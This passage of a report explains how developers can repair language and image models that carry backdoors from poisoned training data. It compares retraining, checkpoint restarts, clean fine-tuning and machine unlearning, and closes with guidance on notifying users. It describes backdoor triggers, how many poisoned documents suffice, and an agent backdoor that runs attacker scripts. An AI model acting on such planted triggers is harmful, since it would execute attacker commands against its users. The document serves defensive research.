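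Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. They acknowledge that all their triggers were sequences of three uncommon words, so the models may have learned only to ignore such strings. There is little reason yet to expect the method to work when the trigger is an ordinary file path.

Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Souly and colleagues planted the same language-switching backdoor using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three versions worked almost perfectly at first, then weakened at different rates during clean training. The one that initially weakened fastest was later stronger than one of the others. A developer therefore can't predict how much clean training will be enough.

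### Retraining and earlier checkpoints

Retraining from scratch on clean data is the most reliable repair, but only if the developer has found the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that any poison still in the data can put the backdoor into the new model.

For language models, the risk probably depends on how many poisoned documents remain, not on what share the developer found. Suppose an attacker planted 500 documents of the gibberish kind and the developer found 80% of them. The remaining 100 would be too few to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the attacker had planted 2,000, finding 80% would leave 400, which would be more than enough.

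Developers usually save checkpoints, copies of the model from different points in training, and restarting from one can avoid repeating the whole run. A clean checkpoint, from before any poisoned document was used, is hard to find because training programs normally shuffle the data. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the run, so going back to before that point is almost the same as starting again.

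A checkpoint saved 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of those documents. That wasn't enough to plant the gibberish backdoor, so resuming from there with clean data might be a good compromise. But it might be enough to plant other behaviours, so the developer would have to test the result.

Checkpoints are much more useful when the poisoned data was introduced late in training. If it was only in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the model from before fine-tuning and repeat that stage without it, which usually takes a small fraction of the compute used for the original training.

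### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a model so that it behaves as if some of its training data had never been used. Researchers developed it largely for privacy and copyright requests. If it worked, it would suit poisoning well, because it aims to match the results of retraining while using much less compute.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. The models were a small image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures and GPT-2, an old language model, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. Most tests poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the data.

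None of the methods matched retraining across the attacks. Results were best for an attack that simply made the image classifier less accurate. With 1,250 poisoned pictures, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Further training on the remaining clean pictures raised its accuracy to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% it reached after retraining. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training updates for the poisoned pictures, reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories.

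Attacks on particular inputs were harder to undo. Further training on clean data generally failed to remove them, even though overall accuracy stayed high. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

A common test of unlearning, which checks whether someone can still tell that a record was in the training data, was also misleading. Most of the methods did well on this test, but the researchers could still find traces in the models of random noise they had added to some of the training examples.

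Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poison may move a model's parameters further than clean examples do, so undoing it takes more training than the budget allowed. It may also move them in a direction that training on clean examples doesn't reverse. They found support for both, but in much simpler models. The second explanation fits Bouger and colleagues' result that training on ordinary text didn't affect the backdoors, while training on text with the trigger removed them.

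Newer results are somewhat better but don't change the overall conclusion. *MUBox* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning methods, again found that success varied a lot with the type of attack, even when the developer had identified the poison. *DUP* (2025) describes a method that detects poisoned examples in language models' data and then removes their influence, and reports consistently better results than earlier methods. The method's designers also ran the evaluation, so independent tests would be useful.

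Most developers won't have a complete list of the poisoned data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get rapidly worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of it. To deal with this, *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) proposes adding new parameters to an image classifier, steering the effects of the bad data into them, and then deleting those parameters. Schoepf and Foster's method also works from a partial list, and it cut the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method.

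Another approach uses a checkpoint without restarting from it. In *Revisiting the Past* (2025), the developer uses an earlier checkpoint to estimate how the unwanted records change the model's parameters. Calling that change v, the repaired model is

θ_repaired = θ − αv,

where θ is the finished model's parameters and α sets the strength of the correction. An optional term adds back the effect of data worth keeping. The tests covered forgetting facts and books, so they don't show whether the method can remove a hidden trigger.

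Removing a backdoor can also damage the model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one removal method that changes parameters made the model less useful, probably because the backdoor and some of the model's legitimate abilities relied on the same parameters. For now, developers can try unlearning from a list of bad records and test the result, but it can't replace retraining where a failure would be dangerous.

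### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Nearly all the bad records and the full training budget | Any poison left in the data may take effect again |
| Restarting from an earlier checkpoint | A saved copy from before most of the poison | Shuffled data rarely leaves a clean copy |
| Further training on clean data | Good data, preferably with the trigger in it | Hard to predict if nobody knows the trigger |
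| Machine unlearning | A nearly complete list of bad records | Success depends on the attack; the model may get worse |

The right choice depends on what the backdoor could do and how expensive the model is to retrain. A bird-identification model is small enough to retrain in a day or so, and more complex repairs are hardly worthwhile. If the backdoor makes a large chatbot slightly favor one brand, it may be reasonable for developers to warn users and leave the poisoned data out when training the next model. Developers should immediately take an agent offline if it might run an attacker's commands, even if its replacement is an older and weaker model.

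While developers work on a repair, they can reduce the danger by blocking a known trigger before it reaches the model and by limiting what an agent is allowed to do. Hu and colleagues' attack made the agent download and run a script, so an agent without permission to do that would be much safer whatever the model wrote.

After the repair, the developer should repeat the trigger tests and compare the model's general abilities with those it had before. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors during training to study how long they last. These could also help test a repair. If the harmless backdoors survive it, the attacker's backdoor probably has too, although removing them doesn't prove that the attacker's is gone.

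### What to tell users

Users of an affected model need to know which versions are affected, what the model might do, how sure the developer is, and what to do now. The developer of an invented bird app could write:

"BirdSpotter 3.0 and 3.1 were trained on 412 altered pictures in Garden Birds 1.2 (registry entry PD-2026-0007). They may label any bird a hawk if the picture contains a yellow square. We reproduced this in our own tests. Please update to 3.2, which we retrained without those pictures. If you built another model from 3.0 or 3.1, please rebuild it from 3.2 and warn your users."

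A developer that hasn't tested the model yet should say so in the notice and give a date for the next update. It shouldn't cite unchanged benchmark scores as proof that the model is safe.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. It should still notify users, because they may have kept code or medical advice that the old version produced. If people download the model, the developer can only publish a new version and ask them to switch. A detailed notice also helps attackers, so it's better to have the repaired version ready before publishing the notice, unless people are already being harmed.

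No developer appears to have publicly warned users that a model was trained on a poisoned public dataset. This is unsurprising, since confirmed cases of poisoning are so rare. Some models may still have been affected, because a developer could retrain a model without disclosing it.

The closest comparison is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, a dataset that contained unlawful images, though not because of poisoning. In his 2023 report on those images, Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. Runway, which had published the model on Hugging Face, left it there until August 2024. ABC News reported that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Developers who had built products on the model wouldn't have learned from that explanation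 that its training data had a problem.
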